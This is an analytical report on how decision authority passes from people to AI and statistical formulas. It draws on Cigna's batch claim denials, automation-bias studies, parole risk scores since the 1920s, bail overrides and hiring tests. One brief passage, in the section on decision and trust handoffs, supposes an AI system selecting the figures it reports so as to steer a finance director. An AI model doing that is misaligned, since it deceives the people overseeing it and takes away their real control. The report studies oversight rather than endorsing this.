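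Advice is a better substitute for delegation when decisions are rare and large. A company that chooses a factory site once every five years can take an extra week to think. AI developers offer some evidence, since they compete fiercely and know the technology best. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier, where "leads" means that Claude does most of a task while people supervise and approve the result. Senior staff still make the major decisions about whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to remove people from these decisions too, and say that AI companies expect a complete handover of AI research between 2027 and 2028.

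### Rules that bind every rival

Governments could stop the race by requiring human approval everywhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a formal argument for this kind of intervention. In its model, competing firms automate until workers and owners are both worse off, and only a tax on automation changes their incentives. The model covers jobs rather than decision authority, and it has only one period, so it can't predict how fast a handover would be. But it suggests that firms might welcome a rule that they would never adopt alone.

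Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight as one remedy but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. Firms that profit from AI can also spend some of their profits on lobbying. *thezvi* adds that firms could comply by hiring people who sign whatever the AI proposes, and that a reviewer who argues with the AI and slows things down is likely to be replaced.

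The economist Tyler Cowen argues instead that widely owned AI systems would keep each other in check. *thezvi* replies that wide ownership itself creates the pressure to hand over authority, because every owner has to give their AI more freedom or lose to someone who does.

The international part of this argument is strong for software, finance and weapons, but weak for parole, child custody and planning permission, because a faster agency abroad can't take over those cases. Rules that keep people in charge of those decisions could last for decades.

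### Deciders without rivals

Competition can't force a parole board to hand decisions to AI, because the board can't lose its prisoners to a faster one. AI Futures Project replies that laggards don't matter much. Some government archives still resist computers, but the politicians above them win elections on social media, and the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments' political staff and the military. This is a reasonable answer to the question of who will hold power, but in giving it AI Futures Project concedes that competition won't force a fast handover of parole decisions.

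Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that governments want cheaper administration even without a rival. A legislature can cut a parole board's staff while the board's caseload grows. But budget pressure is weaker than competition, because a slow parole board doesn't go out of business.

Staff can also create pressure to hand over decisions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, workers hand tasks to AI to save themselves effort, even when this harms the organisation. The resulting mistakes erode trust, and informal rules then restrict AI to safe tasks. People may also intervene less simply because the AI improves. Anthropic reports that human interventions in its staff's coding sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over about four months, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

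If competition drives the handover, routine decisions in crowded markets should be handed over first, especially where results show quickly, as in trading and some kinds of lending. Parole decisions should be among the last. The view would be hard to defend if firms in such markets still had people approving every routine decision several years after AI could make those decisions just as well and more cheaply, and had lost no business as a result.

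## The view that control passes while people still sign

A law or a company's rules can keep a person in charge of every decision while an AI system settles most of them. The system ranks the options, summarises the evidence and recommends one answer, and a busy person approves it. Real authority then moves to the system without any formal act. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the examples of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Both still approve the final decision, but much of the choosing happens before they see the case.

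This view is compatible with either of the other two. Institutions could keep their rules for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while competition makes each signature cover more cases. The date the rules change would then be weak evidence of when control passed.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

One of the clearest examples involves no modern AI. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain low-cost claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it would accept for each diagnosis. A computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an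 average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. According to a later article, which the physicians' group PNHP reprinted, Cigna's target for handling a request to approve treatment in advance was four minutes. At that speed, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 60 doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Former Cigna doctors confirmed they had used the system for quick denials.

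Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them, because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The requirement that a doctor review each denial had therefore protected patients partly because it was expensive to meet. Batch signing let Cigna avoid that expense while still having a doctor sign each denial, although Maryland's insurance regulator doubted that signing without further review would satisfy state law.

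Whoever edited the list held most of the real authority. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that adding it would lead to 17,800 denied claims a year and save $2.4 million, and they went ahead. They had thus decided thousands of claims before patients filed them. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient who appealed, himself a physician, got a $350 blood test paid for only after a second Cigna doctor had upheld the denial and an outside reviewer had overruled both doctors.

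PXDX also suggests that institutions have not always ignored formulas. Cigna adopted this very simple rule more than a decade before the reporting on it, and a survey of who formally made the company's decisions would have missed the change.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a distinction that Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project made in March 2026. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions, even if a person formally approves them. In a trust handoff, AI systems become able to seriously harm people, who have to trust the systems not to do so.

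Cigna handed over decisions without handing over trust in this sense, since a list has no aims and officials could read every line. A finance director might do the opposite, making every investment decision personally but relying on figures that only an AI system can compile and nobody can check. If the system began selecting figures to steer the director, the decisions would pass to it too, so the two handoffs can't always be separated. Weak review makes both more dangerous, because a reviewer who misses accidental errors is unlikely to catch deliberate ones.

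### How many errors a reviewer could catch

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends an outcome for every claim, and each reviewer has six hours a day to check its work. Of the system's errors, 30% are misread numbers, 30% are numbers from the wrong record and 40% are misapplied rules. Checking the numbers takes one minute, comparing the records takes three more, and working through the rules takes another 11.

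An experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors people catch when they do look. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. With these rates, the caseload determines how much a reviewer can catch:

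| Cases per reviewer per day | Time per case | Checks completed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 minutes | Numbers, records and rules | 60% |
| 90 | 4 minutes | Numbers and records | 48% |
| 360 | 1 minute | Numbers | 25% |
| 18,000 | 1.2 seconds | None | 0% |

For example, in four minutes the reviewer catches 82% of the misread numbers and 77% of the wrong records. Each type makes up 30% of all errors, so the reviewer catches about 48% of the total (0.3 × 82% + 0.3 × 77%). Extending the review to 15 minutes adds only 12 percentage points, because people are bad at catching the remaining errors even when they look for them.

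A better AI system can make the same reviewer less useful. If the system stops misreading numbers and confusing records, its only remaining errors are misapplied rules, and the four-minute reviewer catches none of those.

These figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. Beck and colleagues planted errors in four of the seven tables they scored, and people may be less alert when errors are rare. Having enough time also doesn't ensure a careful check. In the experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did catch more errors once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants.

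Reviewers also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, and reviewers who spend four minutes on each claim correct 24 of those errors but wrongly change 2% of the other 950 decisions, or 19. Review then prevents a net five mistakes. If the system improves to 10 errors in 1,000, the same reviewers correct about five and introduce about 20. The office would then make fewer mistakes if reviewers signed everything unchanged, so even a conscientious manager has a reason to discourage overrides.

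### Why reviewers stop disagreeing

Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this group made fewer corrections than the other half. The effect was small, and their accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference.

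Disagreeing at work can be much harder than typing a number. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In the article that PNHP reprinted, a former reviewer recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job on other cases in four minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of real oversight that, where an organisation measures speed, overriding should not harm a person's career.

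Whoever controls what reviewers see can also influence them without making a recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The missing marks alone seem to have misled them, though the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

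In management, the reviewer may see only a summary. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a process in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. Each step can be done competently and still drop an assumption that the recommendation depends on. Hill offers a theory without data, but the problem is familiar from organisations that don't use AI.

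Asking the system to reconsider may not help much either. Park compared one model before and after its developer trained it to follow chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context contained legitimate reasons to do so.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might one day hand decisions back, and advises against dismantling human decision-making institutions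 in the meantime. If the Polish result holds up, the staff of those institutions will also need to practise without AI.

### How much people defer

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

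Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. About 70% chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

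People defer to other people much as they defer to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So a parole board that almost always follows its interviewer may be a good model for a board that almost always follows a machine.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Low rates also appear outside the professions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West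 Point cadets with the general public at identifying aircraft, and found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9% and the public at 9.0%.

Some people hold on to their authority even when they would do better to give it up. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little, but the doctors clearly weren't just signing off on the model's answers.

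The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Much of the variation probably depends on how easily a person can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as long as making one. This evidence suggests that people are most likely to lose control where an AI system does long work that ends in a short recommendation, which is also where it saves the most money.

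### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments rely mainly on human reviewers to protect against bad automated decisions. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls this the default answer in US policy on government AI. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

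Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. At Cigna, for instance, the doctor's name was on the denial letter, but the patient could not see who had written the list.

The first flaw is not universal. Green's own survey includes child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had real authority and seem to have used it well, overriding many of a risk tool's mistakes. Judges also have real authority and often override risk scores, but mostly for the worse.

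Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This is more demanding than a signature requirement and would presumably delay many systems. Unlike a signature requirement, it would also force agencies to collect evidence about their reviewers.

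### Telling a real signature from a nominal one

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the obvious measure but isn't enough by itself. For example, three imaginary offices each handle 1,000 claims, and the AI system gets 50 wrong in each.

| Office | Overrides | Errors corrected | Good decisions spoilt | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
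| East | 30 | 24 | 6 | 32 |
| West | 30 | 2 | 28 | 76 |

North's reviewers have authority in name only. Reviewers at East and West have real authority and override the system at the same rate, but West would do better without its reviewers. Overriding 30 claims at random would correct one or two errors, so West's staff apparently know almost nothing that the system doesn't. An institution therefore needs to count its overrides and use Meehl's check on how often they are right.

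As with the Pennsylvania parole board, a low override rate may mean that reviewers agree with the recommendations rather than defer to them. To find out which, an office can plant cases with known errors while reviewers have their normal caseload, and count how many they catch. It should also have reviewers decide some cases before they see the recommendation. In the *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) experiment, recommendations changed how much evidence people required before saying yes, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Measures of overall performance can miss this change, even though it affects who gets a benefit or a loan.

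Outsiders rarely see figures like Cigna's, which came from internal records. UnitedHealth, another insurer, had to turn over internal information in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 about its nH Predict algorithm (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The rules about who must sign are public, but most evidence about who actually decides is not, so forecasters who rely on public records will tend to date the handover too late.

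## Parole: a century of risk scores

American parole boards, which decide whether to release prisoners before their sentences end, have had statistical scores for longer than almost any other institution that makes decisions about individuals. Most boards now use one, but very few are required to follow it. The history of parole therefore shows that a formula can spread widely without gaining much formal authority.

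### Burgess's 21 factors

In the mid-1920s, a supervisor and three assistants handled parole for the more than 7,000 people in Illinois prisons. They couldn't review every case, and they spent two or three minutes with each prisoner whose case they did review (Harcourt, 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). The files were so jumbled that a researcher often needed a whole day to sort and read one.

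The chairman of the parole board asked a team of academics to study the system. Their 1928 report included a statistical analysis by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Burgess took the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and looked for facts that distinguished those who had broken parole from those who hadn't. The 21 factors in the resulting score included the offence, the man's work record and his "social type" (such as hobo, gangster or farm boy). A man got one point for each factor on which his group had a better than average parole record.

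Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the table that Burgess produced:

| Points | Men | Share who broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Harcourt presents the range from 1.5% to 76% as a result for all 3,000 men, but the table covers only 1,000. Burgess's *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936) gives the same range for the prison at Joliet alone.

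Three prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do, and Grove and Meehl know of no earlier test of a formula against experts. They report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, whereas the score covered every man. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, since people who can skip the hard cases should do better on the rest.

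The score also had an advantage. By Schuessler's account, Burgess awarded points according to how the men in the sample had behaved, so the table partly described outcomes that were already known. Grove and Meehl consider this problem negligible, but they describe the method differently, saying that expert opinion determined which factors counted as favourable. A later test gives some reason for caution. In 1935 Barkev Sanders built a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on 2,838 others released in the following months. In the first group, violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst, but in the second the pattern was erratic.

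### How useful the early tables were

Burgess's table would have improved yes-or-no predictions only modestly. Someone who expected all 1,000 men to succeed would have been wrong about 285 of them. With the table, the same person would have predicted failure only in the bottom two groups, where most men did fail. That would have correctly identified 76 violators but wrongly predicted failure for 34 men who kept their parole, leaving 243 errors, or 15% fewer. In 1949 the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan applied this kind of test to 22 published tables, and Schuessler reports that errors fell by an average of 16%. The improvement was small because most prisoners had scores near the middle, where the risk was close to average.

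The same table would have helped a board much more with choosing whom to release first. If a board had paroled only the 405 men with 12 or more points, about 28 would have broken parole, compared with about 115 if it had picked 405 at random. So Schuessler's disappointment with the tables depends partly on judging them by how well they sort people into successes and failures, when a board may only need to rank them.

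The tables also went out of date. Illinois introduced a new one in 1938, based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935. When Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were on average about 13% lower than predicted, and they had fallen at every level of the score. Ohlin later found the same problem in a sample of 8,013 and worked out a way to correct the table every year.

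This decline complicates Burgess's evidence that the scores were working. In 1936 he reported that parolees from one Illinois prison had broken parole 40% less often than the table predicted. About half of that gap disappeared once he accounted for the board choosing lower-risk prisoners. He credited much of the rest to better supervision, but a table based on the 1920s may have overstated the risks in the 1930s.

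### From one state to most of them

The Illinois parole board began using Burgess's method in 1932 or 1933, four or five years after the 1928 study. In 1933 the legislature provided for sociologists and actuaries to prepare a prediction for every prisoner the board considered. John Landesco, who had worked on the study and then joined the board, had pressed for the law. By 1939 the board had three of these specialists.

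The score was advisory from the start because Burgess, its inventor, did not want it to decide cases. He warned that it would not serve its purpose if the board used it "too mechanically". Board members also had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history, a parole officer's account of the job and home the prisoner would have on release, and an interview. Burgess thought they should also consider public feeling, especially in notorious cases.

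Other states were slow to copy Illinois. Schuessler wrote in the mid-1950s that it was still the only state that kept such data current and used them to select prisoners for parole, and Harcourt reports only one other by 1961. California and the federal government adopted scores in the 1970s. In *History, Race, and Prediction*, a review of Harcourt's later book on the subject, Gross (2008) says that twenty-six other states had followed by 2004.

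The federal version, the Salient Factor Score, used seven factors. Most concerned criminal history, such as earlier convictions and the person's age when first committed to an institution, but drug use and employment also counted. Its designers kept Burgess's method of adding up points because staff could do it easily. California's first score had four factors, including race.

Any growth curve fitted to these counts has to allow for the falling number of states with parole, because the share of boards using a score can rise when boards without one disappear. Illinois, the first state to adopt a score, had little use for it after abolishing parole release in the late 1970s. By the time of Gross's review, twelve states had stopped using parole in new cases.

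The count of states also depends on how adoption is defined. Prison Legal News' *Computer Risk Assessments Gaining Popularity in Granting Paroles* cites at least 15 states that required their corrections systems to use computerised assessments. This is well below Gross's figure for 2004, although the article appeared more than ten years later, presumably because fewer states require a computerised tool than have a board that uses some kind of score.

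### Why it took so long

Harcourt blames the delay on a lack of money rather than will. This fits Illinois well. In 1927 the legislature expanded the board to a supervisor and nine members and paid for investigators, and the score followed within six years. California, by contrast, had a single parole officer from 1914 and no real field staff until the 1930s. A board can't calculate a score if it can't afford to collect facts about each prisoner's work, family and past.

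Upkeep was expensive too, because a board needed trained staff to keep its table accurate. Cost therefore explains more of the delay than the price of a printed table would suggest.

Cost doesn't explain why only one other state had followed Illinois in using prediction tables by 1961. Illinois had paid for its tables during the Depression, and other states could have borrowed its method and tested it on their own records. Schuessler mentions political, legal, economic and ideological obstacles without saying which mattered most, and adds that the tables had not greatly reduced uncertainty about individual prisoners. These weak results probably contributed, because 16% fewer errors gave a board that already distrusted statistics little reason to change its mind.

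The biggest change in the 1970s was political. In 1970 every state gave its parole board wide discretion over release. Maine abolished parole in 1975, and by 1996 more than ten jurisdictions had ended parole release and another 25 had adopted guidelines for it. Critics had attacked parole boards and judges for inconsistency and racial bias, and a published score gave a board some defence against both charges. The federal score still used Burgess's arithmetic, so better statistics can't explain much of the change.

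The timing doesn't prove that attacks on discretion caused risk scores to spread. The number of people in state and federal prisons grew from under 200,000 in 1970 to more than 1.3 million in 2001, and heavier caseloads would also have made a quick score attractive. But if distrust was the main cause, a forecaster should pay as much attention to scandals involving human decision-makers as to improvements in AI.

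Distrust of experts doesn't always lead to the use of formulas, however. When a legislature abolishes parole, it replaces the board's judgement with a release date set largely by the sentence, not with a prediction.

### Boards that look at the score and refuse

In *Parole in Perspective*, Wang (2025) examined the 35 states where boards still decide many or most releases. Most of the boards used a risk score at some point, and departures from it were common. Alabama and West Virginia publish enough data to compare recommendations with decisions. In every month of the data, both states' boards granted parole far less often than their guidelines recommended.

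Wang finds that when parole boards depart from guidelines, they generally do so to keep people in prison. Burgess had described the likely reason in 1936, when Chicago newspapers were running editorials with titles such as "Sloppy Parole". Newspapers report crimes by parolees but ignore parolees who stay out of trouble. A board that keeps a harmless person in prison also runs little risk of being found wrong, because nobody can see what that person would have done if released. A board that releases someone on the basis of a favorable score therefore risks blame that it could avoid by refusing parole.

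*Prison Legal News* describes a case of this kind. A man who had killed a ten-year-old neighbour when he was 13 applied for parole 11 times without success. He got out in 2012, aged 41, after an assessment rated him a low risk, and the victim's family were shocked. The score may well have been right, but the family's objection was not really about the chance of another crime.

The best estimate of the harm from such refusals comes from New York. In 2011 the legislature told the state's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted a commercial risk score called COMPAS. The board still released just under 20% of applicants between 2012 and 2015. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, trained their own machine-learning model on 4,168 men released in that period, using 91 facts about each, and then ranked all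 the applicants by predicted risk. The predicted risks of the men the board had released were fairly similar to those of the men it had refused.

Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate, or released the same number and roughly halved the arrest rate. Both results hold even if the men the board refused were twice as likely to be arrested as the model predicted.

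Studies of parole usually can't show how refused prisoners would have behaved if released, but this one could partly check. The board had refused parole to 6,784 men who later left prison when their sentences expired and whose records covered the next three years. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately, though it slightly underestimated arrests for violent crime. This is much better evidence than a comparison limited to parolees, although the men were older when they left prison than when the board refused them parole.

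The law lets the New York board consider more than risk, and critics said that it often refused people because of the original crime, so its decisions don't necessarily show that it predicted badly. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge this and don't recommend using their model to decide cases. Their estimate is best read as the extra prison time and arrests that resulted from the board's other aims and its errors combined.

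The release rate then rose to 31% in 2017 and 44% in 2018. Laqueur and Copus point to critical press coverage in 2016 and the governor's appointment of six new commissioners in 2017 as possible reasons. The board had adopted COMPAS years earlier, so the new commissioners seem to have had more effect than introducing the score did.

Risk scores can affect who gets parole even when they are only advisory. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) studied Pennsylvania's board after it began to receive computer forecasts of reoffending. The forecasts apparently had no effect on the overall release rate, but they did seem to change which prisoners the board released, so the board gave up a little of its control over that choice.

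### Judges who override the default

Courts use similar scores for bail and sentencing, and researchers have measured overrides by judges more closely than overrides by parole boards. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default was release without money bail, but judges could override it.

Judges usually overruled the recommendation to release these defendants without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment as Criminal Justice Reform* (2018), the defendants' release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of them without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

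The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. More than half of that gain had gone by early 2016, as judges returned to their old habits. (The rise is larger than four points presumably because many defendants who no longer had to post bail would have managed to pay it.)

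Kentucky gave its score more formal authority than Pennsylvania's parole board gave its interviewers in the 1970s. But the Pennsylvania board almost always followed its interviewers, while Kentucky's median judge rejected the default in most cases. Ranking the two by their formal rules would therefore give the wrong order for their actual authority.

In Virginia, judges consulted risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed sentences, but that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, though judges appeared to use the scores less over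 time.

When Virginia judges overrode the risk score, they were consistently lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Many people think that the young deserve less punishment for the same act. A better prediction wouldn't change the mind of a judge who holds this view, because the score only predicts reoffending and the judge is also considering what the defendant deserves. The leniency would fail Meehl's test of whether overrides improve accuracy, but it would be a mistake only if the judge's sole aim were to prevent crime.

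An institution can hand a decision to a formula with little argument if everyone wants the same measurable result. Parole boards and judges weigh punishment, mercy and public confidence as well as the risk of reoffending, so a more accurate risk score settles only part of the decision.

### The few rules that bind

*Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use these instruments, says that states have made them advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory. Kentucky's default is a partial exception. *History of Risk Assessment*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes four generations of methods, beginning with professional judgement alone, and says that the later ones do not replace such judgement. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court similarly allowed judges to consider a score but not to let it determine a sentence.

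Some researchers think this caution has wasted the scores' potential. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, argue that the way courts have introduced bail scores has limited progress. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposes that well-validated scores should dictate most pretrial detention decisions, arguing that they are probably more accurate than judges and would reduce detention considerably. The Kentucky figures make that reduction plausible, since judges there mostly overrode recommendations to release. They also suggest that a presumption in favor of following the scores would achieve little unless judges found it hard to override.

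Wang reports that under Hawaii's presumption of parole, the board must release a prisoner whom an assessment rates as low-risk unless the prisoner meets certain exceptions or the board can show good cause to refuse. The score therefore sets the default, and the board must justify departing from it. The score's authority in practice depends on how readily the board finds good cause, and states publish almost no data on how such presumptions work. New Jersey has had a different kind of presumption in favour of parole since 1979, and experts there complain that the board fails to honour it.

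Louisiana seems to have gone furthest in the opposite direction. In August 2024 it became the first state since 2000 to abolish parole, though some prisoners remain eligible. Its board reportedly uses a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica reported in 2025 that prisoners now need a low-risk score to get a parole hearing. If so, a score above the cut-off automatically denies a prisoner a hearing, while the board keeps its discretion over everyone below it. The Oregon psychology department divided its applicants in the same way, but a rejected student could apply elsewhere.

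Hawaii's board can refuse parole to a prisoner with a favourable score, whereas Louisiana's board apparently can't release one with an unfavourable score. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, but legislators may find it easier to make a score binding when it keeps people in prison than when it lets them out, because they risk less blame. Even in Louisiana, the score will bind the board in fewer cases over time, because the state has ended parole for most new prisoners.

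## Hiring: why recruiters kept their own judgement

Most employers still seem to use their own judgement to make the final hiring choice, although software now rejects many applicants before anyone reads their applications. This suggests that accuracy and competition are not enough to move decisions from people to formulas. If they were, hiring should have changed early, because employers, unlike parole boards, compete with one another.

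### How much a rule improves hiring

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students. In each sample, experts and a formula had combined the same kinds of facts, such as test scores and interview ratings. The experts knew the jobs and organisations involved, and many had more information than the formula used.

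The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with later results, and the experts' at 0.28. Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well and the employer hires the 30% with the highest predictions. Picking at random would give 50 good hires in every 100. If ability follows a bell curve, using the experts' predictions would raise that to about 63, and using the formulas' would raise it to about 71.

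Kuncel and colleagues describe this as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, which slightly overstates the gain because the 0.44 assumes that the employer knows the ideal weights. An employer that estimated the weights from past staff and applied them to new applicants could expect about 0.40, or 69 good hires. On the same estimate, formulas lose their advantage in predicting who will advance in the organisation. Still, before any such correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students whose teachers had rated them.

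### Managers who overrode the test

Those comparisons come mostly from research exercises. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied hiring at 15 firms that used an online test to assess applicants for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to take the rating into account but let them ignore it.

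Even so, the test helped. New staff stayed about 25% longer after a site introduced it. This mattered a lot to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

The 445 managers still often went against the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a green or yellow applicant for a red one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Those who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner. The estimates imply that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep new staff about 15% longer than a firm whose managers often did (the 90th).

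The managers might have seen something in an applicant that the test had missed. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed in the job about 14% longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be due to chance. Some firms also recorded output per hour, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

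Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like a manager overriding the test. Their finding held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, so refusals probably don't explain it. The result may not carry over to complex work or to teams, where a manager's impression could be worth more.

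Hoffman and colleagues in effect applied Meehl's check on overrides to tens of thousands of hires, and the managers who overrode recommendations most often failed it. These managers also had little chance to improve, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

### What employers say they do

In 1987 Ryan and Sackett surveyed 163 members of the main American society for industrial psychologists, who presumably knew the research better than most employers. Only 2.5% combined information about candidates mechanically. Another 41.8% looked at a formula's prediction and then made up their own minds, and the rest used judgement alone.

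*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022), which cites those figures, reports two new surveys of people involved in hiring. In a mainly German sample of 92, 87% most often used holistic methods, usually in a team discussion. In a mainly American sample of 228, 82% did.

Neither sample represents employers in general. More than half of the first group belonged to a LinkedIn group for people interested in evidence-based hiring, so it probably overstates the use of formulas. The second group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After reading an explanation of the two methods, only 7% correctly classified three example decisions. Neumann and colleagues trust the German survey more. The surveys also don't establish a slow rise from 2.5% to 13% or 18%, because Ryan and Sackett asked different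 people different questions.

### The reasons they give

Neumann and colleagues asked everyone who didn't always use a formula why not, and respondents could choose several reasons.

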